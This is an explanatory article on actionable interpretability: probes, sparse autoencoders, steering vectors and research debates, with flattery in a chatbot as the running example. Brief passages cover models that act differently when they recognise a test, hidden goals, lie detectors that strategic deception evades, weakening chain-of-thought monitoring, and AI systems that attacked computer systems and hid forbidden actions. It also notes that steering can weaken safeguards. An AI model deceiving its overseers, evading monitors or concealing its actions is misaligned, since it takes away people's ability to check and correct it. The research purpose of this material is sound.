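# Actionable interpretability: using a model's internals to change what it does

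## What does it mean to act on a model's internals?

Actionable interpretability is the use of what researchers can read inside a neural network to change how the network, or the system built around it, behaves. Suppose a developer's chatbot flatters its users. She has recorded the numbers that the underlying language model computes while it writes and found a pattern in them that grows stronger whenever a reply flatters the user. She can subtract that pattern each time the model runs, train the model against it, or leave the model unchanged and withhold answers when the pattern is strong. She could instead ignore the pattern and add "do not flatter the user" to the model's instructions.

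### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward block then works on each token's list separately. Both blocks add to the list and leave what was there in place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update, minus a rescaling step, as

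x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feed-forward(x_mid)

The running list x is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Since the stream is a running sum, an engineer can add her own numbers to it between two layers, and the later layers will process the changed sum.

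### Concepts as directions

An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. For many properties of text, going from an example without the property to one with it shifts that point in roughly the same way each time. Researchers represent this shift as a fixed vector, called a direction, along which the property varies.

The simplest way to find one is a difference of means. The developer collects flattering replies and plain replies to the same questions, runs both sets through the model, and averages the activations h at a chosen layer:

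w = mean(h, flattering replies) − mean(h, plain replies)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the two sets have in common. If activations had only three numbers, and the two averages were (5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1), the difference would be (4, 0, 0), and the first number would represent flattery. In a real model, the difference is spread over many numbers. The developer must also decide what belongs in the flattering set. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reserves the term for explicit positive evaluation of users or their work, which leaves out subtler forms of affirmation such as accepting the user's framing.

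Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed a praise direction in this way. They took sums and simple factual questions, varied whether the user's proposed answer was right, and added praise of the user to some of the replies. In Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the direction distinguished the praising replies from about the eighth layer onward, and it was close to perpendicular to the directions for agreeing with the user. The directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), but their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The researchers wrote the praise into the replies themselves, so the praise direction may partly reflect the presence of flattering words in the text.

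Treating a concept as a direction is an approximation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where it fails, including language models that represent the days of the week as a circle, or the numbers in an addition problem as a spiral. These cases refute the strong claim that models represent every feature as a direction. The weak claim, that they represent some features this way, is nearly impossible to refute because it allows for exceptions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. The result can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a small model trained on games of Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

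Directions for different features also overlap slightly, because models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. They do this by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. In addition, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can include other features that co-occur in those examples. If the flattering replies are also longer, the developer's direction will partly represent length.

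*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means direction meant for sycophancy captured agreement in general. Steering against it reduced correct agreement on hard facts by 30% when the question had a neutral framing, but by only 3% under the casual framing used to collect the training activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues could distinguish sycophantic from correct agreement because they had labelled true and false claims separately. This can't be done with a dataset that only contrasts agreeing with disagreeing.

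There also need not be a single correct direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared existing directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which were not designed to address sycophancy, with one that was. The role directions were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one. Even so, on average, three selected roles reduced the models' preference for the answer that matched the user's opinion 68% as much as the purpose-built direction did in Google's Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen figure may overstate the roles' specific effect, since random vectors of the same size also lowered the preference on average, and part of the reduction may come from disturbing the model in any direction. "The flattery direction" therefore means a direction that tracks or shifts flattery in the settings where it has been tested.

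### Reading a property: probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe turns an activation into a verdict with one line of arithmetic:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as the activation h, the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products", and b is a constant that sets the threshold. With w = (4, 0, 0) from the example above, w · h is 20 for the average flattering activation and 4 for the average plain one. Setting b to −12 shifts the midpoint between them to zero, so the developer can treat any positive score as flattery. She can take w from the difference of means, or use an optimiser to adjust w and b until the scores match the labels on her examples.

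A probe can find only the properties that researchers thought to label. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add that a probe detects correlations, so it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. They suggest using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) dispenses with labels. It is a small network whose first layer converts an activation into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and whose second layer rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

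h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is a learned direction, called a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is currently active. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original while keeping the number of active features low. After training, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label. The best-known example, which Lee and colleagues cite, is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers increased its strength, the model's text shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

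The approximation in that formula can be poor. In a 2024 experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. An SAE may also have no usable feature for the concept someone needs. For example, SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. A developer could therefore find no feature for flattery and not know whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to capture it.

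### Explaining a behaviour and changing it

A feature may be readable from an activation even though the later layers do nothing with it, so Lee and colleagues separate the claim that activations carry a feature from the claim that the model uses it. Testing the second claim requires changing the activation and observing the output.

Vennemeyer and colleagues added their praise direction to the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B, the rate of praise rose by 9.3 percentage points, averaged over the layers where they tried it, while the larger of the shifts in the two kinds of agreement averaged 0.4 points. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, praise rose by 38.8 points and the side effect on agreement was 7.9 points. These results are good evidence that the direction has a causal role. The developer needs more evidence, because she wants to reduce flattery and the experiment increased it. The study's more natural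 conversations don't provide that evidence, since those benchmarks test deference to a user's claims and don't directly test praise.

A developer can fix a fault in a model without learning its cause, and even a detailed description of a mechanism may not change what anyone does. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call work "actionable" only if its insights guide decisions aimed at a goal outside interpretability.

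### The places where one can act

With a direction or a probe in hand, the developer has six places to use it.

| Place | What she does about flattery | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at run time | Subtracts the direction while the model writes | The computation, for as long as the subtraction is on |
| Training data or loss | Drops examples that score high on the probe, or penalises the direction during fine-tuning | The weights, through training on fixed examples |
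| Reward | Marks down the model's own replies when their activations show flattery | The weights, through reinforcement learning |
| Weights | Locates the weights that produce the flattery and edits them | The weights, directly |
| Architecture | Builds a model with a labelled internal variable for praise, which she can set | The design, before training starts |
| Surrounding system | Blocks a high-scoring answer, or sends the request elsewhere | What the user receives |

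The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Most of these routes already have working examples. Orgad and colleagues describe a robotics study that identified which training demonstrations hurt performance and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. They also describe concept bottleneck models, which route a network's computation through concepts people defined in advance. For rewards, Vennemeyer and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophantic outputs with penalties from a linear probe.

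Run-time changes are easier to reverse than weight edits, which matters in practice. A developer can switch off a subtraction from the model's activations for a single request, but an edit to the weights is present in every copy of the edited model.

Acting on the surrounding system, unlike acting in the other five places, leaves the model unchanged. If a probe blocks or reroutes flattering replies, the weights and activations stay the same, so the model still produces those replies but the user no longer sees them. Anyone who runs the same weights without the probe gets the flattery back. The surrounding system still belongs on the list because the decision to block an answer depends on something read from inside the model. Blocking can also be enough for a company that only needs to keep certain answers from reaching customers.

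### White-box methods and their black-box rivals

A white-box method directly inspects or edits a model's activations, gradients or weights. (A gradient measures how much a result would change if one internal number changed slightly.) A black-box baseline is a simpler alternative that does not interpret any of these. Common baselines are prompting, ordinary fine-tuning, filtering the training data by its content, and running a classifier on the model's text.

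Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't count as acting on a model's internals in this sense, even though it alters the weights and computes gradients at every step, because it requires little understanding of the network. The developer gathers examples of friendly but unflattering replies and runs a standard training procedure, which is the same whether or not she knows where in the network flattery is represented. This is also true of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small additions to the weights. Orgad and colleagues draw the same line. They want interpretability to show a gain over methods that "do not require deep mechanistic understanding", such as targeted prompting and small LoRA adapters.

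Some methods use the model's internals for only part of the process. If a probe selects the examples and ordinary fine-tuning does the rest, the fair comparison is with the same fine-tuning on examples that someone selected by reading the text. If the developer subtracts the direction instead, the comparison is with adding a sentence to the prompt. A probe that blocks answers should be compared with a classifier that reads them. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a text classifier to count praise in their models' outputs.

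Simple remedies have been used in this kind of case. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI suspects that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the change. Two days after the rollout, the company rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step required examining the model's activations. But by OpenAI's account the new prompt mitigated only "much of the negative impact", and a rollback requires an earlier version without the fault.

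## Why judge interpretability by what it changes?

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by rewriting a prompt and restoring an older version of the model, and neither step required examining the model's activations. Developers who have such remedies will want to know what they gain by studying a model's internals. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to make that question one of the main standards for judging their work.

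Their definition requires actionable work to guide decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. Suppose the developer finds a direction for flattery and then adds "do not flatter the user" to the prompt, as she had already planned. Her finding may be correct, but it changed no decision, so it is not actionable. It would meet the definition if it led her to subtract the direction or stop relying on the prompt.

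People other than developers can also act on interpretability findings. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a doctor who learns that a model leans too heavily on a patient's demographic details and stops trusting its predictions. They also cite Schut and colleagues, who extracted chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero program that human grandmasters could learn.

Other researchers use "actionable" differently. In work on automated decisions about people, an explanation is actionable if it helps a person see what to change to get a different result, such as raising their income to qualify for a loan. In a 2026 position paper, Barbiero and colleagues call a definition of interpretability actionable if researchers can use it to derive concrete rules for building models. These are differences in vocabulary, and a method can meet one of these standards and fail another.

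### Concreteness and validation

Orgad and colleagues place work on two scales of actionability. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from "could inform safety research" to full implementation details. Validation is how much evidence they have that the action is useful.

In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's feed-forward blocks work as a memory, in which "keys" match patterns in the text and each match adds a stored "value" to the residual stream. They recommended no particular action, so their paper is low on both scales. In 2022 Meng and colleagues built on this idea to develop and test a method for editing facts in a model's weights, which puts their paper high on both. Some papers specify an action precisely but don't test it, including some that propose ways to verify scientific models so that people can trust their predictions. Orgad and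 colleagues give no example of a vague proposal with strong evidence behind it, and one is hard to imagine, because an action must be specified before anyone can test it.

The two memory papers also show why a low score on both scales shouldn't count as failure. The 2021 paper had no tested application when it came out, and its practical value appeared only when other people built on it. Orgad and colleagues accept this, and call such exploratory work imperative for the field.

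### Why so little of the work gets used

They put much of the blame on incentives. Reviewers can accept an interpretability paper for the novelty of its method alone, and they may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, shared benchmarks help correct for this, since a new image classifier has to beat the old ones. Interpretability researchers have few agreed benchmarks and often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, so the best of these can still perform worse than a well-written prompt.

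Interpretability research often doesn't study models under practical conditions. Many studies examine how a model chooses a single next token in a simplified task, whereas people use models to write long answers. Many papers also never say what anyone should do with the findings. At a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. This is a rough indicator. Counting a paper when only one reviewer objected pushes the figure up, but the share could well be higher among interpretability papers in general, because these papers were submitted to a workshop on actionability. Mosbach and colleagues (2024) looked at citations and found that other researchers cite interpretability papers but mostly don't credit them with any change to training, architecture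 or evaluation.

Even a method that works may go unused. Using it usually requires detailed knowledge of model internals and specialised software, and few people outside the field have either. Most methods also require access to a model's weights and activations, which companies often keep private for their most capable models.

These complaints are older than the workshop. Doshi-Velez and Kim warned in 2017 that, without clear criteria, researchers might favour methods that appeal to intuition over methods of practical value. In 2023 Stephen Casper argued, in a series of posts written from an engineer's point of view, that weak evaluation was holding back progress towards practical tools. Since then, interpretability teams at two leading AI companies, which do have access to their own models' weights, have reached similar conclusions about their own research.

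### Two companies change course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 1 December 2025 by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, explains why their team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. That would mean recovering the whole computation, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. The team now calls its approach pragmatic.

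A pragmatic project starts from a goal that would help AGI go well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for the real one. Here, they take a model that already behaves differently when it recognises a test and try to suppress the difference. They consider a proxy task good if success at it would convince them they were closer to the goal.

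They then try the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or adding a steering vector, and design something more complex only if these fail. In the case they cite most, an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well as SAEs.

Their experience with SAEs did much to change their minds. The team worked on SAEs for much of 2024 and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but the researchers could not say how accurate an SAE needed to be or what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. The results were often poor, and the team cut back its SAE work. They still rate SAEs highly for finding things that nobody had thought to look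 for.

They list several obstacles to full reverse-engineering, including superposition and the approximation error of SAEs, which "shows no signs of going away". When a researcher disables one component of a network, others may compensate, in which case the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the disabled component does. Current models also work through long conversations and use outside tools, which makes their computation much more complicated.

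All of this is a team's judgement of its own record. Its claim that it would have learned faster by working on proxy tasks is plausible but untested, because no comparable team spent 2024 on them. Google DeepMind's claim about other people's research is only that one more researcher is more likely to have an impact by working on safety-relevant tasks with modern models. It doesn't rule out that reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment.

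A year later, on 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

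Google DeepMind's explanation is largely disappointment with earlier methods, whereas Lindsey stresses a growing need. Developers commonly check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning.

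These are good reasons to want a working way to read activations, but they don't show that one exists. Lindsey lists improving and evaluating such monitors as future work.

### Curiosity and deadlines

David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, published a defence of curiosity-driven research eight days after Google DeepMind's post. He argued that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to actionable insights. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post argued similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how mechanics and evolution would change the world, so requiring researchers to explain in advance how their work will have an impact may steer them away from the most important discoveries.

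Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, but they don't ask every project to have an immediate use. Google DeepMind goes further, recommending that a researcher explore for a fixed period, then look for a task that can validate what she has found, and move on if she can't find one. The team aims for two weeks of exploration in its own work, but expects the best length to vary between researchers.

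This rule still allows researchers to pursue a falsifiable idea out of curiosity, because the task can be a test of understanding. For example, a researcher who thinks she knows why a model behaves deceptively can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then check. The rule does exclude ideas that need three years to become falsifiable.

The choice between them depends partly on how much time there is. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it favours projects that would be useful by then. It concedes that some of its reasons for urgency won't persuade a reader who is confident that AGI is far off. That part of the disagreement is about a forecast, and we will eventually learn whether it was right. But people with the same forecast could still disagree about how many researchers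 should follow their curiosity in the meantime, because that is a question of priorities.

### Is full understanding within reach?

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious programme that Google DeepMind left. He led the 2024 experiment in which replacing GPT-4's activations with SAE reconstructions removed much of the model's ability, so he knows how far current tools fall short. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest may give the same answers for as long as anyone is checking.

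Google DeepMind's researchers agree that such cases matter, but doubt that handling them requires anything close to a complete explanation. They point out that the people who steered Sonnet 4.5 understood the model very incompletely. The two sides therefore have a factual disagreement about whether near-complete understanding is achievable and whether partial understanding will be enough for the hardest cases.

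Some recent evidence bears on whether it is achievable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claims that large networks are far tidier than researchers had believed. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main function. He also argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, the first obstacle on Google DeepMind's list. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions ranging from talk of a historic moment to interpretability researchers, including Gao, calling the work "fine". Mowshowitz considers it an important update, but he warns that the two figures in the apparent jump from 1.7% of neurons being interpretable to 90% are not directly comparable.

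If the estimate holds up, it weakens one argument against the ambitious programme. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still need to explain how thousands of them combine to produce a refusal or a lie. The other obstacles Google DeepMind identified, such as self-repair and long chains of tool use, would also remain.

### When the measure replaces the goal

A field that rewards measurable results may improve its measurements without improving anything else. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind itself raises this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

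One recommendation is that researchers regularly attack their own proxy tasks, try their methods on different kinds of data, and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal. The advice is sound, but it depends on someone noticing when a task needs replacing. Researchers may have no direct way to tell, because a proxy task stands in for models that don't exist yet.

A related criticism is that focusing on metrics can take attention away from understanding. A method can meet its target for the wrong reason, as the random vectors in the sycophancy experiments showed. Google DeepMind describes the same problem in work on evaluation awareness, where a change in behaviour may be a side effect of the intervention.

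In reply, both groups argue that practical tests can serve understanding. Orgad and colleagues think that applying a finding tests it more strictly, because an artefact of the analysis is unlikely to work in practice. Google DeepMind gives the example of Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. Anyone who finds the goal has understood something about the model. The argument works for tests of this kind, but it is weaker for a test that only measures how often an unwanted behaviour occurs, since a damaged model may also produce less of it.

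### What exactly is the task?

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that both proposals define their central term too loosely. Two groups of researchers can test whether SAE explanations help an auditor, measure different things and reach conflicting results without knowing why. With Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, she proposes writing each task as a formal decision problem.

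Her example is an auditor who must decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments. The state s is the truth of the matter, 1 for toxic and 0 for clean. The action a is to flag the model or not. The signal v is what the auditor sees, such as a prompt, the model's continuation and a list of the most active SAE features. The scoring rule u(a, s) gives one point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one. To these Hullman adds the true joint distribution of signals and states, which determines how informative the signal is. Two quantities then describe the task:

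score without the signal = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

best possible score with it = E over v of ( max over a of E[u(a, s) | v] )

E stands for an average over the true distribution. In the first line, an ideal auditor knows only how common toxic training is and picks the best single action. In the second line, she picks the best action for each signal she might see. The difference between the two scores is the value of the information.

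Suppose half the models had toxic training, so auditors score 50% without the signal, and even an ideal auditor would score only 54% with it. An SAE explanation that raised real auditors' scores from 50% to 52% would deliver half of the possible improvement, but it would look useless because the task was too weak to test the method.

Hullman concludes from this that typical explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner, because they are computed from the model and the case at hand. Changing the explanation method therefore leaves the best possible score unchanged, though explanations can still help real people get closer to it. Her argument depends on the explanation containing nothing beyond what the inputs and outputs imply, which may not be true in her own example. Two models with different training could write the same continuation with different activations, and the SAE features would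 then carry information that is missing from the text.

She also finds that user studies often score participants by a different rule from the one they were told, or tell them no rule at all. This makes poor results impossible to interpret, and researchers can fix the problem whatever they think about pragmatism. Her framework also doesn't force a choice between action and understanding, because an experimenter can ask the auditor to estimate the probability of toxic training and score that estimate too.

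Hullman's criticism is about how to specify a test, and Orgad and colleagues could adopt most of it without giving up their argument. It doesn't establish which decisions are worth studying, and Hullman acknowledges that someone still has to choose.

### Safety and capability

Orgad and colleagues count any practical gain, including better model performance. Some researchers think safety should be the only goal. They worry that methods that make models easier to improve will also speed up the development of more capable and more dangerous systems.

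An example from Orgad and colleagues gives some support to this worry. Researchers studying transformers found induction heads, parts of the attention blocks that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads help explain how a model learns from examples in its prompt. State-space models, a rival design, traditionally lacked such a mechanism. Orgad and colleagues report that the finding directly influenced Mamba, a newer and more capable state-space model.

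They answer that interpretability should serve the people who use AI, who benefit from both safety and performance. This states a preference but doesn't estimate how much interpretability research accelerates AI development, and one example can't settle that. Even with a good estimate, people would still have to make a value judgment about how much acceleration to accept in exchange for safer models. Safety and performance are also hard to separate in practice, since a developer who removes flattery from her chatbot makes it both more trustworthy and a better product. Google DeepMind chooses its problems for their relevance to safety, but anyone can use the published methods for something else.

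## How does steering a running model work?

A developer can intervene in six places, and the quickest to try is the activations of a running model. Steering means changing these activations while the model writes. To steer against flattery, the developer needs a vector that represents it, a layer at which to apply the vector, and a strength. She also needs a way to tell whether steering has made the model less flattering or just damaged it.

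### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Our developer starts with two sets of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in the property she cares about. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, took 400 general statements such as "Life is what you make it" and asked the model for its thoughts on each. They put an instruction in front of half the prompts. For the concept "fear of marriage", the instruction was to personify someone with that fear. Our developer could put "flatter the user" in front of half her questions.

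The steering vector v is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, so it depends on the choice of comparison set. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, distinguish a contrastive set, which expresses the opposite of the concept, from a random set, which merely lacks the concept. Some concepts have no obvious opposite. The method in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) doesn't need one. It averages the activations over text with the property, then subtracts the average over a sample of general training text.

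The developer must also choose which token's activation to record, and this choice can decide whether steering works at all. Chat models mark the start of their turn with a few fixed formatting tokens, and researchers often record the activation at one of these. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared four of these tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the prompts and the extraction method the same. With the first token, steering succeeded for 74.5% of the fears they tested and 72.5% of the moods. With the third, it succeeded for 10.3% of the fears and 99% of the moods. A failed attempt to steer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable direction for a concept.

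### Adding, removing and capping

The formulas are simplest when v has unit length, which the developer gets by dividing v by its own length. The dot product h·v is then the projection of h on v, or how far the activation reaches along that direction. To add the vector with strength α, she computes

h' = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. To remove the direction entirely, she subtracts the projection:

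h' = h − (h·v)v

To cap the projection within a range, she moves it only if it falls outside:

h' = h + (c − h·v)v

Here c is the value in the range closest to h·v. If h·v is already in the range, c equals h·v and nothing changes.

For h = (2, 1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection of h onto v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Adding 3v to h gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose projection is 5.0. Removing h's component along v gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose projection is 0. Capping the projection at 1 gives (1.4, 0.2, 0), while capping it at 4 leaves h unchanged.

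The three operations affect plain replies differently. Suppose flattering replies have an average projection of 5 and plain replies an average of 1. Adding −4v brings a flattering reply down to 1, but it also pushes a plain reply to −3, a value the model may never have produced during training. Removing the direction puts both at 0, slightly below normal for a plain reply. A ceiling of 1 brings the flattering reply down to 1 and leaves the plain one unchanged.

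### Choosing a layer and a strength

Researchers usually try many layers, because no general rule identifies the best one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tested a vector for the topic of weddings at each layer of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. The vector had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at the sixth, where more than 90% of the model's texts mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

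The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of the steering vector. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), vectors from a probe needed an α about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors for a comparable effect in two small models. To account for this, researchers can scale every vector to unit length or express α relative to the typical length of the residual stream at the chosen layer, so that a strength of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as an average activation.

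The steering code adds αv to the residual stream after the chosen layer, and does so again for every token the model writes.

The developer must measure the target and the side effects together, or the search for a strength will favor values that damage the model. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) selects the strength α on one set of questions and tests it on another. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 4 for expressing the concept, following the instruction, and being fluent. The benchmark combines these scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2, and a single 0 makes the whole result 0. These scores cover only the steered answers, so the developer also needs to test the model on tasks unrelated to flattery, such as arithmetic and factual questions.

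### Two methods from 2023

Turner and colleagues' method, activation addition, computes a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations at selected token positions. GPT-2 XL originally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The method needs no training, so a researcher can test an idea in minutes.

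Activation addition reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, an open model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. But it also made the text less natural, raising its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, acted on a narrower part of the network. Each attention block contains many attention heads, small units that work in parallel and each add something to the residual stream. The researchers took questions that invite common misconceptions, paired them with true and false answers, and trained a separate probe on each head's output. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted only the heads with the most accurate probes:

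head output' = head output + ασθ

The vector θ is the truthful direction for that head, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. An α of 5 therefore shifts the activations by five standard deviations, whatever the head's natural scale. The code applies the shift at every generated token.

Steering raised the share of truthful answers that Alpaca, an early chat model, gave on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. The questions used to find the directions also came from TruthfulQA, and the gains were smaller on three other benchmarks, so part of the improvement may have been specific to that kind of question. A model can also score well on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so Li and colleagues multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for being informative. They found that adjusting α to raise one score lowers the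 other. They offer no theoretical way to set α, because the right balance depends on whether a user minds a false answer more than an unhelpful one.

### Clamping a feature, or learning the edit

A developer can also take her direction from an SAE. Having found a feature f with current strength a, she fixes its strength at a chosen value c, which researchers call clamping. In the residual stream, this amounts to

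h' = h + (c − a)f

Clamping adds c times f if the feature is inactive, and nothing if it is already at c. In 2024 Anthropic clamped the bridge feature at a high value for a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

Clamping may work in some cases where a difference of means fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a nonlinear classifier can read from the activations but a linear one can't. For these concepts, the direction that best separates the examples points away from the directions that influence the next token, so adding it has no effect. Across 24 pairs of opposing concepts, a measure of how well a linear method could read the concept predicted the largest effect of steering, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The paper suggests that SAE features could steer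 some of the concepts that linear methods miss, and describes Golden Gate Claude as consistent with this. This is still a conjecture, since a single demonstration could have other explanations.

Representation fine-tuning, or ReFT, replaces the hand-made vector with a learned one. Wu and colleagues, who invented it, freeze the model's weights and train a small function to edit the activations at chosen layers and token positions so that the model's outputs match a set of examples. LoRA trains its small additions to the weights in a similar way. Orgad and colleagues count ReFT as a practical result of interpretability because findings about internal representations inspired it. But as with ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can use ReFT without knowing where the model represents flattery, so the edit may be harder to explain.

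### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

In the 2025 preprint *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin first described a method for finding directions on a larger scale, which they published in *Science* in February 2026. The method uses a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns which directions in the activations matter for predicting a label.

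The algorithm starts with a predictor f, which estimates whether the concept is present by comparing an activation with labelled examples. At each example, the gradient ∇f gives the change to the activation that would raise the estimate fastest. The algorithm averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

M = average of ∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ

The matrix M then determines how much weight the predictor gives each direction when it compares activations in the next round. After the last round, the steering vector is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) orients it so that higher projections correspond to the presence of the concept. Unlike a difference of means, which uses only the two averages, this predictor also uses how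 the individual examples are spread around them.

The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, kinds of expert, and fondness for particular places. To find a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", they compared 100 related prompts with 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The team found that newer and larger models were easier to steer, that vectors transferred between human languages, and that several vectors could be combined. They could test only open models. The same tools can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards.

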